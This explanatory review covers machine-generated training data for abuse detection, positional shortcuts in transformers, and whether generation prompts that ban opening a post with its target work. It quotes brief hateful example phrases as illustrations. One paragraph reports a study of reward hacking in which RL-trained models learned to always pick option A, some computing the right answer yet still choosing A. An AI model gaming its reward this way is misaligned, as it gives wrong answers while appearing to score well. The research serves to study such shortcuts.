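# Position and wording artefacts in machine-generated training data for abuse detection, and the generation instructions meant to prevent them

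## What is abuse detection trained on, and why generate the data?

Abuse detection means automatically deciding whether a post is hateful or otherwise abusive, and sometimes which of its words make it so. Social media companies use it to remove posts and to choose which ones human moderators review. The usual tool is a classifier, a model that learns from posts people have labelled and then labels new ones. Good examples are scarce, and since about 2020 researchers have increasingly had language models write them. These synthetic posts are easy to produce in large numbers, but they can carry regularities that come from the writing model or its instructions, such as a recurring insult or an attacked group that always comes first in the sentence. A classifier may learn those regularities instead of what makes a post abusive.

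### Labelling posts and labelling spans

Most datasets label each post as a whole. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 hate speech datasets in 36 languages. In 34 of them, annotators only chose between abusive and not abusive. Another 54 use hierarchical labels, and 43 of those start with the same choice. Labels on individual words are rare, and the survey cites only three works that use them.

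A label on a whole post leaves out the reason for the decision. *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling* (Calabrese, Ross and Lapata, 2022) illustrates the problem with a reader who knows no rules and has only labelled examples. The reader sees that "Immigrants are parasites" is abusive and "I love artists" is not, and must then judge "Artists are parasites". The two examples suggest different answers. If the reader also sees "I hate immigrants" (abusive) and "I hate artists" (not abusive), most people would choose "not abusive", because every post about artists so far has been acceptable. They would be right, but they would be relying only on the name of the group, because nothing in the examples explains why artists should be treated differently from immigrants.

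A platform's policy is the set of written rules it gives its moderators. The relevant rule, modelled on Facebook's standards, forbids dehumanising comparisons aimed at a group because of a protected characteristic such as race, religion, disability or immigration status. Profession is not a protected characteristic. "Artists are parasites" contains a target ("Artists") and a dehumanising comparison ("are parasites") but no protected characteristic, so under this policy it is an insult and not hate speech. "Immigrants are parasites" breaks the rule because "Immigrants" is both the target and the protected characteristic.

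Calabrese and colleagues built a dataset on this reasoning, PLEAD (Policy-aware Explainable Abuse Detection). It contains 3,535 English posts. Annotators marked spans (stretches of words) in the posts and assigned each span to a slot, the role it plays in the post. A post's intent is its overall class. Each hateful intent corresponds to a rule in the policy and requires a fixed set of slots.

| Intent | Slots the post must fill | Posts in PLEAD |
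|---|---|---|
| Dehumanisation | target, protected characteristic, dehumanising comparison | 883 |
| Threatening | target, protected characteristic, threatening speech | 585 |
| Derogation | target, protected characteristic, derogatory opinion | 994 |
| Pro hate crime | hate entity (such as Hitler), support | 173 |
| Not hateful | no complete set, or a complete set with a negative stance | 900 |

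The negative stance in the last row covers counter-speech. "It's nonsense to say that Polish people are nasty" has a target, a protected characteristic and a derogatory opinion, but its author rejects the opinion. Annotators mark the words of rejection as a separate slot, and a post with that slot counts as not hateful.

The posts in PLEAD are human-written, but Calabrese and colleagues took them from an earlier dataset whose contributors were trying to fool a classifier. Most of the non-hateful posts are therefore close to hateful ones, but lack a single slot or contain counter-speech. Three annotators marked the spans in each post. They agreed fairly well on protected characteristics and much less on derogatory opinions, where the shared words made up a little under half of the longer span. An expert who reviewed half of the annotations still approved more than 90% in almost every category,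 since two people can mark different words in a post and both be right.

Span labels can help moderators work faster. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) had 25 professional moderators at Snapchat judge posts with and without labelled spans. The spans cut the time per post by 1.34 seconds (7.4%) without reducing accuracy. Showing only the text of the relevant policy rule did not change the moderators' speed. The spans came mostly from PLEAD's human annotators, because no model was reliable enough to supply them. The best model at the time had an F1 of 52.96% when it had to reproduce the intent and all the slots, against 74.84% when it only had to tell hateful posts from the rest. (F1 is a score that falls both when a classifier flags harmless posts and when it misses abusive ones.) Liu, Liu and colleagues continue work on both tasks in *TAMA*, which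 labels 9,386 posts aimed at public figures on X with the type of abuse and the abusive phrases.

### Why researchers generate posts

Abuse is harmful but makes up a very small share of what people post. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. Across eight languages, an average of 0.29% were hateful. At that rate, a team would have to read about 345,000 random tweets to find 1,000 hateful ones. *Rise and Pitfalls of Synthetic Data for Abusive Language Detection* (Casula, 2024) estimates that finding 1,000 abusive posts would mean reading over 33,000, but it uses the highest rate from earlier work, 3%, which covers abuse more broadly. Even at 3%, annotators would spend nearly all their time on posts that aren't abusive.

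Abuse collected from real posts is unevenly spread across target groups. In HateXplain, a widely used dataset of posts from Twitter and the social network Gab, three groups account for 44.4% of the labelled posts and the ten rarest together for 2.7%, according to *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues also tested Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, on posts about 34 groups. Its F1 was 92.8% for posts about Christians and 63.5% for posts about straight people. They attribute such gaps partly to sparse training data, which is plausible, but the test does not separate that cause from others.

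Languages are covered no better than groups. Among datasets in eight major languages, *From Languages to Geographies* (2024) puts the English share at 39% in 2023, down from 100% in 2016. Wang and colleagues, who searched differently and covered more languages, saw no such decline. Outside the best-covered languages, there may be almost no labelled data. *Hate Speech Detection in Limited Data Contexts using Synthetic Data Generation* (Khullar, Nkemelu and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of 463 studies in which Hindi accounted for 4% and Vietnamese for less than 1%. Both languages have plenty of ordinary text online but lack labelled hate speech, a shortage that *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) still lists among the field's open problems.

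Labelling is slow and expensive, and it can harm the people who do it. Casula cites a 2022 lawsuit against Meta in Kenya, in which a worker at an outsourcing firm alleged extremely low pay and widespread trauma among content moderators. Annotators of research datasets see the same kind of material, but less of it. For PLEAD, Calabrese and colleagues asked annotators for consent twice, gave them posts in batches of 30 and let them quit at any point.

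Some conversations are very hard to collect. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026) studies bullying among teenagers, where law and research ethics restrict access to what minors write and slang changes so fast that datasets soon become outdated. Platforms have a similar problem, according to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), because moderators cannot label examples of new slang or coded hate as quickly as it spreads. Existing datasets also shrink. Casula points out that researchers often share tweets only as ID numbers to protect privacy, so once the platform deletes an abusive tweet, its text can no longer be retrieved.

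A language model can generate posts about any group, in many languages, so training data need not come from abuse of real people. Researchers usually prompt a model, filter and label its output, and train a classifier on the result. In the *PersonaHate* project, Zhang and colleagues presented the task as fiction, asking for a monologue of two or three sentences in which a given character expresses a positive or negative view of a given group. They combined 2,285 character sketches with 34 groups and sent the prompts to eight language models. They then removed refusals, cleaned the remaining text and had several judges label each post, because models do not always produce a hateful monologue when asked for one. This gave them 791,000 labelled posts, from which they drew a training set of 67,000 balanced across the groups. A small classifier trained on this set reached an average F1 of 77.5%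 on four outside benchmarks.

*Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues, 2025) describes U-PLEAD, a synthetic training set generated from labels. Each prompt lists spans and their slots, and the model writes a post around them. In one of their methods, Khullar and colleagues machine-translated English hate speech into Hindi and Vietnamese and replaced the attacked groups with ones that people attack locally, instead of having a model write new posts. Kath and colleagues argue that people still need to check the posts, however they are produced, because some models refuse to write certain kinds of abuse and others produce it readily.

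### Artefacts and shortcuts

An artefact is a regularity in a dataset that comes from how the data was made rather than from what the classifier should detect. A shortcut is a rule that a model learns from an artefact. The rule works on similar data but fails elsewhere.

Suppose the owners of a restaurant site want to catch rude reviews, so they ask a language model for 500 rude reviews and 500 polite ones. The model puts the word "honestly" in nearly every rude review and in none of the polite ones. This pattern is an artefact, because real customers also use the word in praise. A classifier trained on these reviews can separate them just by treating "honestly" as a sign of rudeness. It will then score almost perfectly on new reviews from the same model, but on the site it will flag "Honestly, the best soup in town" and miss "The waiter is a fool".

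Datasets of human posts had this problem long before language models were used to generate data. Random samples contain so little abuse that most dataset builders search for it, and 73 of the 135 datasets in Wang and colleagues' survey used keywords or hashtags. The search terms determine the topics, so a classifier can learn to treat a topic as a sign of abuse. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, traced this effect in a collection of about 16,000 tweets that was then the most popular in the field. Much of its sexism concerns women as football commentators, so words like "football", "sport" and "announcer" appear almost exclusively in abusive tweets. The researchers trained a classifier on the collection and tested it on 500 new tweets, picked at random from those that mentioned football or sport. The classifier flagged 70% of them as abusive, but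 the researchers read the tweets and judged at most 5% to be abusive.

They then deleted 25 such topic words from the collection and trained again. F1 on the collection's own tweets fell from 80.49% to 74.72%, although the deleted words made up only about 0.2% of the vocabulary. This drop understates the problem, because they had looked for topic words only among the 100 most predictive words. A classifier could also do well just by recognising a writer's style, since two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets and a single account had written 99% of the racist ones.

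PLEAD did not depend on keyword searches, but it has regularities too. Its annotators marked 919 dehumanising comparisons, and 883 of them are in posts of the dehumanisation class. A classifier that ignored the target and treated every such comparison as hateful would rarely be wrong on this dataset, but it would wrongly label "Artists are parasites" as hateful.

An ordinary test score does not show which rule a classifier has learned. Calabrese and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa five times on the PLEAD dataset to tell hateful posts from the rest, changing only the random starting values. Two runs had the same F1 score, 80.74%. They then tested both on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences for hate speech detectors. One run correctly labelled as harmless 62.86% of the positive sentences that mention a group, and the other only 23.33%. The second had learned to treat the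 mention of a group as a sign of hate.

More careful sampling would not remove every such regularity, because some of them come from society. People compare immigrants to parasites more often than they do women, and a classifier can rely on that pattern as easily as on an artefact. Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues see this as a reason to generate posts, since a researcher can ask a language model for combinations that people seldom write. However, the model also introduces patterns of its own.

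## How does a model come to rely on where words stand?

A language model asked for hateful posts may begin most of them with the target group, as in "Immigrants are ..." or "Women should ...". A classifier trained on such posts can learn that the target comes at the start, and then fail on "I've said it for years, nobody should trust immigrants". "Positional bias" can mean either the skew in the data or the classifier's reliance on it. Because of this risk, Calabrese and colleagues told the model that generated U-PLEAD to keep the target away from the beginning of the post. The evidence that models learn positional cues comes mostly from other tasks, such as answering questions, labelling names and searching documents.

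### How position enters a transformer

BERT, RoBERTa, Gemma and LLaMA are transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and updates the vectors layer by layer. In each layer, an operation called attention compares a token's vector with the others and mixes in information from those that match best. This comparison ignores order, so "Artists hate immigrants" and "Immigrants hate artists" would produce the same vectors unless designers supplied position separately.

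BERT uses an absolute encoding. Its input for the word at place i is a sum:

x(i) = t(i) + s(i) + p(i)

Here t(i) represents the word, s(i) the segment of text it belongs to, and p(i) its position. BERT learns one vector p for each of 512 positions. The first word of every post therefore has the same position vector, which makes it easy to learn the rule that the first word is the target.

Relative encodings change the comparison instead of the input, by adding a term that depends on how far apart two words are. Rotary encoding, which LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen use, turns each vector through an angle proportional to its place. Suppose attention compares vector q at place i with vector k at place j, and R(i) is the rotation for place i. Then

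(R(i)q) · (R(j)k) = q · (R(j − i)k)

and only the distance j − i affects the result. Another scheme, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty that grows with distance.

A model with one of these encodings can still pick out the beginning of a text. Decoders, the transformers that generate text, apply a causal mask, which lets each word draw only on itself and the words before it, so the first word can draw only on itself. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show mathematically in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that the mask favours early words, increasingly so in deeper layers, while distance-based encodings favour nearby ones. Decoders also give disproportionate attention to the first few tokens, whatever they mean, as Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) note in *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias*.

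If the right words always stand in the same place in the training examples, the model can reduce its errors by learning that place as a shortcut, and training on those examples won't correct this.

### Training on answers from one place

*Look at the First Sentence* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports the founding experiment. It used SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages in which the answer is always a stretch of the passage. The models tested give every word a probability of being the answer's first word and another of being its last, so they output a pair of positions instead of writing an answer.

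From the 87,599 training questions, Ko and colleagues kept the 28,263 whose answer is in the first sentence. BERT trained on this subset reached an F1 of 37.48 on the ordinary test questions. F1 measures how many words the predicted and correct answers share. Trained on a random sample of the same size, BERT reached 85.06, so the smaller amount of data explains almost none of the drop. The model trained on the skewed subset scored 85.81 on test questions with an answer in the first sentence and 12.12 on the rest, so a test set with the same skew would not have revealed the problem.

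XLNet, a transformer with relative position encodings, did only a little better, scoring 45.27 compared with 88.32 for its random sample. BiDAF, an older network that is not a transformer, fell to 27.92. The problem is therefore not limited to BERT's position vectors.

Ko and colleagues then shuffled the sentences of each training passage. This spread the answers throughout the passage without changing any wording, and BERT's F1 rose to 81.90. This is the clearest sign that answer position caused the failure. Cutting every training passage down to its first sentence worked almost as well (81.18), although all the answers were still in the first sentence. This is probably because "look in the first sentence" no longer excluded anything, so the model had to learn which words answered the question. Neither method is a good general remedy, because shuffled passages are poor material for learning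 to combine sentences, and both methods could leave a skew in word positions within the sentence.

Their better remedy leaves the passages alone and corrects the training. It starts from an answer prior, a simple table of how often answers occur in each sentence. During training, the model's own probability m(i) for word i enters a combined score:

score(i) = log m(i) + g · b(i)

Here b(i) is the prior's contribution, which in this experiment was 1 for words in the first sentence and 0 for all others. Training turns the scores into probabilities and penalises errors in them. Since the prior already favours the first sentence, the model gains little by learning to favour it too, and has to learn which words fit the question, which the prior cannot supply. For testing, the researchers remove the prior and use m(i) alone.

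The correction's effect depends heavily on the weight g. With g fixed at 1, the prior multiplies the odds of a first-sentence word by only about 2.7, and F1 rose no higher than 42.24. When the model could set g for each passage, g averaged 7.42, which multiplies the odds by roughly 1,700. F1 then reached 81.64, with 79.79 on answers outside the first sentence. On the full, less skewed training set, the correction made almost no difference (88.44 against 88.63). It worked less well on NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles, where it raised the score of a model trained on first-sentence answers from 27.99 to 44.50.

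The bias also weakened when the training answers came from later sentences. BERT scored 43.14 after training on answers from the second sentence and 66.69 after training on answers from the fifth sentence onwards, even though the latter training set was smaller. The first sentence always starts at the same word position, whereas the position where the fifth starts varies between passages. In synthetic posts, a tendency to put the target at the start is therefore the easiest position skew for a model to learn.

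*Look to the Right* (2022) extends the work to relative position bias, in which a model learns to rely on the answer's position relative to other words in the passage. The equivalent in abuse detection would be a target that always comes directly before the insult, wherever the two appear in the post.

### Labelling individual words

Marking targets and threats in a post resembles token classification, in which a model labels every word. Ben Amor, Granitzer and Mitrovic (2023), in *Impact of Position Bias on Language Models in Token Classification*, studied two such tasks, finding names and identifying parts of speech. The usual datasets for these tasks are skewed. In CoNLL03, a set of news sentences, more than half of the labelled person names appear among the first five words, and 80% of the texts have at most 25 words.

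To see whether this matters, Ben Amor and colleagues trained models normally and then repeated each test sentence up to ten times in a row, with a separator between copies. They scored each copy on its own. The words and their immediate context are the same in every copy, so a model that ignored place would label them all alike. On average, performance dropped by 3% to 9%. The results for names in CoNLL03 show that no encoding prevented the loss:

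| Model | Position encoding | F1, original sentence | F1, tenth copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | absolute | 90.66 | 88.35 |
| BERT variant | relative | 90.47 | 85.53 |
| RoFormer | rotary | 85.34 | 81.38 |
| BLOOM (decoder) | ALiBi | 75.15 | 68.80 |
| GPT-2 (decoder) | absolute | 79.16 | 43.30 |

This evidence on the role of skew is weaker than Ko and colleagues', because repeating a sentence changes the input's length as well as the word positions, and nobody varied the skew in the training data. In TweeBank, a set of tweets with part-of-speech labels, the main labels are spread evenly through the tweets, yet BERT's score still fell from 78.63 to 74.40. Only 0.1% of those tweets have 50 words or more, so the model was probably failing at positions it had hardly seen in training. The drops in the table may therefore overstate the danger for short posts of ordinary length.

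Ben Amor and colleagues tried two changes to training. The first shifts the place numbers at random, so a five-word sentence might be numbered 7 to 11 instead of 1 to 5. The second joins several training sentences in random order. On the tenth copy in CoNLL03, shifting raised BERT's score from 88.35 to 89.64, and joining raised it to 90.00. They report an improvement of about 2% on three of their four datasets, but neither method helped on the fourth, OntoNotes.

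Shifting has a further limit for synthetic posts. When a post opens with its target, shifting changes the target's position number, but the target still comes before every other word. Joining posts moves some targets into the middle of a longer text, though each remains at the start of its own post.

### What still holds for current models

Current decoders are newer and far larger than BERT and GPT-2. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them on multiple-choice questions, placing the correct answer first in one run, second in the next, and so on. The gap between a model's best and worst positions was 15.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. With five worked examples in the prompt, the gap for Qwen3-1.7B widened to 56.9 points. Asking models to reason step by step narrowed most gaps, and extended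 reasoning nearly closed them.

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, which holds in comparison with the smallest model, but the trend above that size is uneven. When models answered directly and without examples, Qwen3-235B had a gap of 12.1 points, compared with 6.6 for Qwen3-8B. Language also matters, since GPT-5.2's gap reached 20.8 points in Chinese even with step-by-step prompting. *Beyond Early-Token Bias* (2025) finds that the preferred position depends mainly on the model and is not always the beginning or the end.

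Some direct evidence on abuse comes from *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025). Ghorbanpour and Fraser mixed hateful, offensive or toxic sentences with harmless ones and asked models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to list the numbers of the harmful ones. The models generally found harmful sentences more reliably at the beginning, although in longer inputs they sometimes found those in the middle equally reliably. The inputs were 600 to 6,000 tokens long, while a single post in the source datasets averages about 30, so the result applies more to long threads than to the position of a word within a post.

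All of these tests prompt a finished model. For a classifier trained on synthetic posts, the question is instead what further training on skewed data does. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, answer this for search models, which turn each document into a single vector and compare it with the query's vector. They had GPT-4o-mini write queries about the beginning, middle or end of Wikipedia articles. They then trained eight models on sets of about 41,000 examples, each set drawn from one of the three parts or equally from all three.

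All eight models favoured the position where the relevant text tended to stand in their training data. Qwen3-0.6B trained on beginnings scored 0.672 out of 1 when the relevant text was near the start of a passage and 0.407 when it was far into it. When trained on ends, it scored 0.415 near the start and 0.702 far into the passage. The same happened in a decoder with no explicit position encoding. Balanced data reduced the models' sensitivity to position by 56% to 87% compared with the worst skewed version, and average performance stayed about the same or improved.

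Yu and colleagues requested queries about all three parts of each article, but after they had filtered out unsuitable ones, 70% of the remaining 481,236 concerned the beginning. Asking for balance had not been enough, and they had to discard most of these queries to get even numbers. The models trained on beginnings still outscored the balanced ones, by 0.491 to 0.357, on FEVER, a standard benchmark that favours this bias because its relevant passages mostly come early.

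Models that write their answers can pick up a related shortcut. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, used reinforcement learning to train models on multiple-choice mathematics problems whose correct answer was always option A. Llama 3.1-8B then chose A 94% of the time on problems with shuffled options, and its accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. Some models worked out the right number but still chose A. Larger Qwen2.5 models largely resisted the shortcut, and 200 further training steps on shuffled options repaired some models but not others. However, the correct answer in training always had the same letter as well as the same position, so a model could follow the shortcut by always writing "A", which would not help it copy targets out of different posts.

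### Labelling spans and classifying whole posts

The effect of a skew in target position on an abuse classifier depends on the classifier's output. A span labeller marks which words are the target. If the target always comes first, the rule "mark the opening words" is correct for every training post, hateful or not. A whole-post classifier only predicts the post's class, so the target's position is informative only if the share of hateful posts differs between posts with early targets and posts with late ones.

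| Where targets stand in the training posts | Cue for a span labeller | Cue for a whole-post classifier |
|---|---|---|
| First in every post | "The opening words are the target" | None |
| First in hateful posts, later in harmless ones | The same rule, but only for hateful posts | "A post that opens with its target is hateful" |
| Spread evenly, in the same way in both classes | None | None |

A dataset can therefore be safe for one task and misleading for the other. If the target appears in each position equally often in both classes, a model can't use position to predict the label. But if the target always comes at the opening, the model can still learn to locate the span by position alone.

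The position of insults in training posts may affect a whole-post classifier even when it does not distinguish hateful posts from harmless ones. The search models in Yu and colleagues' experiment also compress a whole text into one representation, and after skewed training they became worse at using text from other positions. A classifier whose training data contains insults only at the end of posts might likewise overlook one at the start. This is an inference from search models, and abuse classifiers may behave differently.

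How directly a span labeller can use a rule about position depends on the form of its output. BERT in Ko and colleagues' experiment outputs word positions, so such a rule gives it an answer directly. The models for PLEAD write out the words instead. Calabrese and colleagues designed the first of them to copy each span from the post, attach a slot to it, and derive the intent from the filled slots by a fixed rule. Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, which Calabrese and colleagues later trained on PLEAD and U-PLEAD, follow the same scheme. For "Artists are parasites", the output repeats the words "Artists" and "are parasites" next to their slots and contains no word positions. The scoring also compares words and slots, regardless of the order in which the model lists them.

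Such a model is less directly exposed, because it has to produce different words for each post and no single position or letter will do. But it still finds those words through attention, which carries information about position, so it could learn to copy whatever comes at the beginning. The fixed rule would then carry that mistake into the class. For example, if the model misses a target late in a threatening post, one of the required slots stays empty and the rule labels the post not hateful.

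Ko and colleagues expected models that generate answers to suffer less from positional bias, but left the test to future work. The later studies do not settle the question. In Ben Amor and colleagues' test, GPT-2 and BLOOM labelled each word rather than writing out spans. Mishra and colleagues' models generated answers, but only single letters. None of these experiments trained a model to copy spans from posts where the target was always in the same place, then tested it on posts where the target was elsewhere. Running Ko and colleagues' design on PLEAD, with one training set of posts that open with the target and an equally large random set, would measure the effect.

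The answer-prior correction could not be applied directly to Gemma or LLaMA, because it adjusts a probability for each position in the text, while these models output probabilities for the next word. Changing the training posts, for example by putting the targets in different places, works with either kind of model.

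## What does forbidding the target at the beginning of a post do?

Prompting is the simplest way to change where targets appear in synthetic posts. For U-PLEAD, Calabrese and colleagues instructed the models generating the posts not to put the target at the beginning. Nobody has measured the effect of this instruction, and the published examples show that the models did not always follow it. If they had, the data would have been skewed in a different way, because some real posts do begin with their target.

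### From labels to a post

Every U-PLEAD post starts as a plan, which is a set of spans from PLEAD with their slots. Calabrese and colleagues combined the spans so that phrases would not appear disproportionately in particular classes.

Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, an open model trained without moralising answers, wrote the first draft. Its prompt contained a few demonstrations (worked examples to imitate), followed by the instruction for the new post. One such instruction was to write a post in which "Polish people" is the target of the opinion "are so nasty" because it belongs to the group "Polish". The instruction ended with a ban on putting "Polish people" at the beginning of the post. Calabrese and colleagues say the ban is meant to avoid a dataset with "strong positional biases".

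GPT-3.5-Turbo then revised the draft to make it more fluent and add any missing spans. The researchers presented the task as a conversation in which GPT-3.5 appeared to have written the Vicuna draft itself. They then repeated the original instruction, so the ban came both before and after the draft.

If a span was still missing, GPT-3.5 got a different prompt containing the post, a list of phrases, and an instruction to work in every phrase word for word, with tags around each. This prompt did not identify the target or mention the ban, so GPT-3.5 could put a missing target at the start without breaking any rule in the prompt.

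| Step | Model | Request | Ban in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Vicuna | Use these spans in these roles | Yes |
| Revision | GPT-3.5 | The same request, repeated after the draft | Yes, twice |
| Repair, if a span is missing | GPT-3.5 | Include all these phrases word for word | No |

Calabrese and colleagues discarded the 5.34% of plans that still failed after several rounds, which left 364,261 posts. They don't report how many of those needed repair, but the TARGET benchmark allows a rough estimate. It came from the same two models with only one GPT-3.5 round, and the researchers discarded every post with missing spans. That left 10,593 of the 16,000 plans, so about a third failed. If U-PLEAD's plans failed at a similar rate, roughly a third of its posts went through the prompt without the ban. The estimate is rough because U-PLEAD's plans range from a single span to about ten,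 and the long ones probably needed repair more often.

### Posts that break the ban

One of the three published demonstrations violates its own instruction. The instruction names "women" as the target and forbids the word at the beginning, but the answer starts with "Women". The researchers chose the demonstrations from PLEAD to match the slots of the new post, so they probably added the ban to existing human posts without checking where the target appeared.

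A model may copy such an example instead of obeying the instruction. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), Camassa and Shiller found that repeated contradictory demonstrations can have this effect, and that standard capability tests poorly predict which models are susceptible. A single contradiction among three demonstrations may not be enough to matter. But the prompts for other kinds of plan also drew on PLEAD, and some may have contained more contradictions.

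The other two demonstrations obey the ban. The answer about Polish people begins "Truly, I have been to Poland and there's nothing to see there", and the target opens the second sentence. In the other, "a breastfeeding woman" starts at the ninth word. But all three answers still put the target before the opinion, two of them directly before it. A model that locates targets relative to the insult, the kind of shortcut studied in *Look to the Right*, could therefore use the same rule as before. "Beginning" is also vague, since a post that puts "Truly," in front of the target technically obeys the ban even though the target is still the first thing of substance in it.

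The published TARGET posts contain violations too. The example for test 2 opens with "Those imams", who are its target. Another post opens with "The Wang family", which the dataset labels as the target, and a third with "The scout", who is probably the target. A post about despotic leaders opens with its hate entity, but the ban may not have applied there, since Calabrese and colleagues describe it only for targets. They picked these posts as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how common violations are.

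Calabrese and colleagues publish no count of target positions for U-PLEAD, TARGET or PLEAD, although counting would be easy because their software already had to find each span in the finished post. They also did not generate a version of the data without the ban and train a classifier on it. It is therefore unknown how far the ban moved targets and whether moving them helped.

One of their error examples might reflect a shift in the target's position. A model trained on PLEAD detected a threat in a post that opens with its target, but missed the same threat in a post that begins "I'm curious to read that some people believe" and only then names the target. The researchers reasonably attribute such misses to unfamiliar context, but the eight extra words also move the target, so the example cannot separate the two effects.

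### How well do models follow such instructions?

Vicuna and GPT-3.5 are old models, and a current one might follow the ban more reliably. Tests of similar instructions go back to IFEval, a 2023 benchmark with 541 prompts. Each prompt has one to three constraints that a short program can check (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026, *LIFT*). Typical constraints set a length or require certain keywords.

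By 2025, even some models with 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval, according to *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025). The researchers argue that models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types of constraint, and they built IFBench with 58 new ones. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it. Some of the new constraints concern position, such as starting with a verb or putting a keyword at a specified place in a specified sentence. On the group that includes these, a version of the 8-billion-parameter model Tülu 3 scored 7.0% before reinforcement learning that rewarded each satisfied constraint, and 48.1% after it.

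GPT-4.1 rated the trained model's answers lower than the original model's on how well they dealt with the underlying request. In one extreme case, the trained model answered a question about flower prices by repeating the required keywords over and over. A generator trained this way might keep targets away from the opening and still write useless posts.

Keeping text out of one position is easier than placing it in an exact position, so IFBench probably makes the ban look harder than it is. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models on constraints more like the ban. When a prompt contained only one constraint, models followed a ban on a word 98% of the time and a rule about the first letter of every sentence 93% of the time. Across prompts with one to twelve constraints, they followed the word ban 90% of the time but the first-letter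 rule only 48% of the time. U-PLEAD's ban resembles both constraints because it forbids a phrase, but only in one position.

The number of constraints matters because a post has to meet all of them at once. If a model met each of four constraints 90% of the time, independently, it would meet all four only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Vasileva found that failures are nearly independent. The rate of meeting every constraint fell below 50% at seven constraints for GPT-5.5, the best model tested, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models. Many of her constraints are harder than including a given phrase, so these thresholds do not carry over directly to U-PLEAD. But even U-PLEAD's simplest plan with a target and an opinion requires two phrases, a relation between them and an opening without the target.

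Asking models to check and revise their own answers helps some more than others. When Vasileva did this, the share of answers that met every constraint rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not change for Claude 4.7 Opus. U-PLEAD's revision step is similar, except that GPT-3.5 revised another model's draft and the prompt only repeated the instruction.

The start of an answer may be an especially difficult place for a ban. In Vasileva's tests with a forbidden letter, 70.6% of the genuine violations came in the first fifth of the response. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied answers that consist of a single word, so a banned word could appear only as the first word. He asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 2,500 questions with an obvious answer and forbade that answer. The chance of a violation depended on P₀, the probability that the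 model would give the word without the ban:

p(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P₀)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The formula gives a violation rate of 17% at P₀ = 0.5 and 39% at P₀ = 0.9. If the same held for openings, the ban would fail most often where it is most needed, on plans for which the model strongly prefers to start with the target. But individual prompts varied widely around the curve, and a longer post gives a model many more natural ways to begin.

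Naming a forbidden word in the instruction can make the model more likely to produce it. In Rana's experiment, the instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes. U-PLEAD's prompts have to name the target because the post must contain it.

Wording also makes a difference, though not simply because negative instructions are harder. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked eleven models for answers of an exact length:

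| Instruction | Answers of the right length |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words" | 49.5% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words" | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 28.9% |
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" | 50.1% |

The last instruction contains two negatives and did as well as the positive one. In a separate comparison of nine models, putting the number at the end of a positive sentence lowered compliance from 54.9% to 36.7%. A positive version of U-PLEAD's ban, such as "begin with something other than the target", might therefore work better or worse than the ban itself. Nobody has tried it, and results from instructions about word counts are a poor guide to how well models follow instructions about position.

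The ban comes at the end of the instruction, which could also matter, but the evidence conflicts. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports that most models follow constraints early in a list more reliably than late ones, most clearly Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models show the opposite pattern. Vasileva shuffled the order of her constraints and found almost no relation between order and success.

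Recent models do well when a constraint applies to a limited part of the text. Goldstein and colleagues had models write some documents from an outline, with each constraint attached to a single section, and others without an outline, with every constraint applying to the whole response. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 on the documents with section-level constraints and 0.71 on those with whole-response constraints. No model scored above 0.85 in any whole-response test. A ban on putting the target at the beginning of a short post is more like a section-level constraint, so a current model would probably obey it more often than GPT-3.5 did.

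Instead of relying on the model to obey, researchers can have a program search each finished post for its target and send the post back if the target comes too early. With an open model like Vicuna, they can also block the target's first word while the model writes the opening. *Don't Say It!* (2026) finds that blocking words this way works almost perfectly in a word-guessing game. In U-PLEAD, blocking would have kept the target out of the opening only in the draft, since GPT-3.5 could still have moved it there during revision.

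### What would perfect obedience do?

If every generated post obeyed the ban, no training post would open with its target, and a span labeller could learn that the opening words are never the target. This rule would be correct for every synthetic post but wrong for many real ones. The first example in the paper by Calabrese and colleagues is a harmless PLEAD post that begins "My friends little girl is mixed race", and the friend's little girl is the target. The demonstration that opens with "Women" also comes from PLEAD. In a longer PLEAD post shown in the paper, though, the target does not appear until the 45th word.

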